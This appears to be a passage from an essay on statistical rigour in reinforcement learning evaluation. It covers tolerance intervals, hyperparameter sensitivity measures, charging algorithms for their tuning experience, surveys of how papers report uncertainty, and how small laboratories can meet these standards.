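An interval around the mean shows how precisely the researcher knows the average, but not what a single new run is likely to produce. A tolerance interval is a range that contains a given share of all the policies an algorithm produces, with a stated confidence. The range from the worst to the best of 20 seeds contains at least 78% of those policies with 95% confidence. With five seeds, that share falls to 34%. Plotting all 20 scores takes one line of a figure and lets readers see any failures.

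### Measuring sensitivity and charging for tuning

A final score for a tuned algorithm does not show how much it depended on tuning. Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define sensitivity as the difference between two averages. The first lets the researcher choose the best configuration separately for each environment, and the second uses the best single configuration for all of them. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the score of configuration $h$ in environment $e$ on a common scale, and $E$ is the number of environments,

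$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h).$$

Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 in one game and 0.3 in another, and a second configuration scores 0.4 and 0.8 in the same games. Choosing the better configuration for each game gives an average of 0.85. Using either configuration for both games gives an average of 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues tested PPO and six variants that rescale its inputs or value estimates. They ran 625 hyperparameter configurations of each on five simulated robots, with 200 seeds per configuration. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity to hyperparameters. The three variants that rescale the estimated advantage of each move raised both the score and the sensitivity. One raised the score more than the sensitivity, and the other two raised the sensitivity more. Reporting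 only tuned scores would have made all three look like improvements and hidden their added sensitivity.

Two algorithms can be equally sensitive to their hyperparameters but differ in how many of them need tuning. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count the fewest hyperparameters that a researcher must tune for each environment to keep 95% of the fully tuned score.

Both measures depend on the chosen environments and on the grid. Adding easy environments, where every configuration does well, can make an algorithm look less sensitive. Adkins and colleagues left out configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs. For the rest, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. This keeps the averages meaningful but leaves out how often training breaks down, a kind of sensitivity that users would want to know about.

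The measure does not work for the plan above because, with one game, the two averages are identical and every algorithm has a sensitivity of zero. The researcher can instead plot the scores of all 50 configurations and the expected best score from $k$ trials, as Dodge and colleagues proposed.

Tang and Zhang, in *Position*, make the more radical proposal that the score should also account for the experience used for tuning. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, every configuration can train on the same data, so the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of configurations. In online reinforcement learning, each configuration has to collect its own experience, so splitting a fixed total evenly among $M$ configurations gives each only $1/M$ of it. Tang and Zhang prove that, in the worst case, no tuning method that treats the algorithm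 as a black box can do much better than this even split.

A comparison can account for tuning by multiplying the experience that an algorithm's best configuration needs to reach a target by $M$, the number of configurations tried. If algorithm X reaches the target in 1 million steps and Y in 2 million, but the researcher tried 81 configurations of X and 27 of Y, the totals are 81 million and 54 million steps. Y therefore ranks ahead, although its best configuration learns half as fast.

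Tang and Zhang compared plain PPO (27 configurations), PPO with GAE (81) and a simpler algorithm, GRPO (9), on five simulated robots. PPO with GAE came first in the usual comparison of best configurations, but plain PPO came first when the comparison also penalized the number of configurations searched. GRPO came last despite its small grid, and it never reached the target in two environments.

The number of tuning runs counted for an algorithm depends on the size of its hyperparameter grid, which the researcher chooses. For PPO with GAE, the grid had three values of the extra hyperparameter. A researcher who fixed it at one sensible value would cut the count to a third without changing the algorithm, and the earlier runs that established which value is sensible would not be counted anywhere. The worst-case proof also assumes that a configuration that starts badly may later become the best,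 but in practice, search methods that drop weak configurations early often work well.

The proposal also conflicts with the recommendation of Gorsane and colleagues to tune all algorithms with the same compute. If every algorithm gets 50 trials, counting the tuning experience multiplies every total by 50 and leaves the ranking the same. Equal budgets suit a simulated game, where more experience takes only compute. Counting tuning experience makes more sense on physical robots, where every trial uses up real experience. A curve of expected best score against the number of trials works in both settings, because readers can look up the ranking at their own budget.

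### How far papers comply

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative games published between 2016 and 2022. About a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Many did not report the evaluation frequency or the number of evaluation games.

Gorsane and colleagues also showed how much the choice of tasks can matter. They used the raw results published with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which cover five runs of four algorithms on 14 maps. On all 14 maps, the algorithm QMIX beat an older one, VDN. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, which is a typical choice, QMIX's advantage disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from less experience.

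*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers that stated the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. The share without a measure of spread hardly changed, from 34% before to 31%. With 29 papers, a share of 63% has a 95% interval of about ±18 points, so the fall may be noise, but the survey shows no clear improvement either.

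No comparable count seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, and individual papers vary a lot. *Meta-World+* (2025), a benchmark of robot tasks, reports ten seeds, interquartile means and 95% intervals. *CIG* (2026), on exploration, uses interquartile means with bootstrap intervals but only five seeds, and calls this "the community accepted way" to get statistically significant results. *RL-IF* (2026), which traces how training data influence an agent, uses at least three seeds and reports standard errors. With three seeds, a bar of one standard error around the average contains the true average only about 58% of the time. Both *CIG* and *RL-IF* answer "yes" to a checklist question on whether they report suitable error bars. These examples suggest that papers have adopted the guides' terms faster than they have increased the number of runs.

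Some evaluation practices may have become less careful. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that researchers now less often tune on one set of Atari games and test on another. To save compute, they also test on different subsets of the games, which can change rankings greatly.

Weak baselines also remain a problem. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) examined published work on teams of agents that learn from recorded data and found inconsistent baselines and evaluation methods. Its simple, well-implemented baselines matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. This is strong evidence about one subfield, and it fits what happened to SimPLe's lead over Rainbow.

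### Can small laboratories meet these standards?

The obvious objection to such standards is that they require too much computation. Stable median scores on Atari need 50 to 100 runs, which Agarwal and colleagues call infeasible for most research projects. If reviewers demanded that many, only large companies could publish comparisons, and a new idea from a small group might never be considered.

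Most of the template adds almost no compute. A researcher with five seeds can state the search ranges, name the tuning opponents, compute a valid uncertainty interval and publish the raw payoffs as easily as one with fifty. Reanalysis needs no new training, as Gorsane and colleagues showed with the StarCraft results.

Fast simulators also help. Singh and colleagues point to environments written in JAX, a programming library that can run the game and the learning algorithm together on a graphics card. Adkins and colleagues used such a setup for 4.3 million runs, which took about 4.5 years of graphics-card time, or roughly 33 seconds per run. At that speed, 1,000 runs would take about nine hours. Each run was only 3 million steps on simple simulated robots, but many card and board games are also simple enough to run this way.

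A fixed minimum of 15 seeds would exclude many groups from research on games such as StarCraft II, which require running a full commercial game. Reviewers could instead ask whether the evidence supports the claim. Five seeds are enough to report that a tuned baseline beats a published method by 30 points, but not by three.

Shared data can close some of the remaining gap. With five seeds per algorithm, the interval for A's win rate against B was ±12 points. If three laboratories used the same code and configurations, and each published the frozen policies from five seeds that the others had not used, anyone could combine them into a comparison with an interval of about ±6 points.
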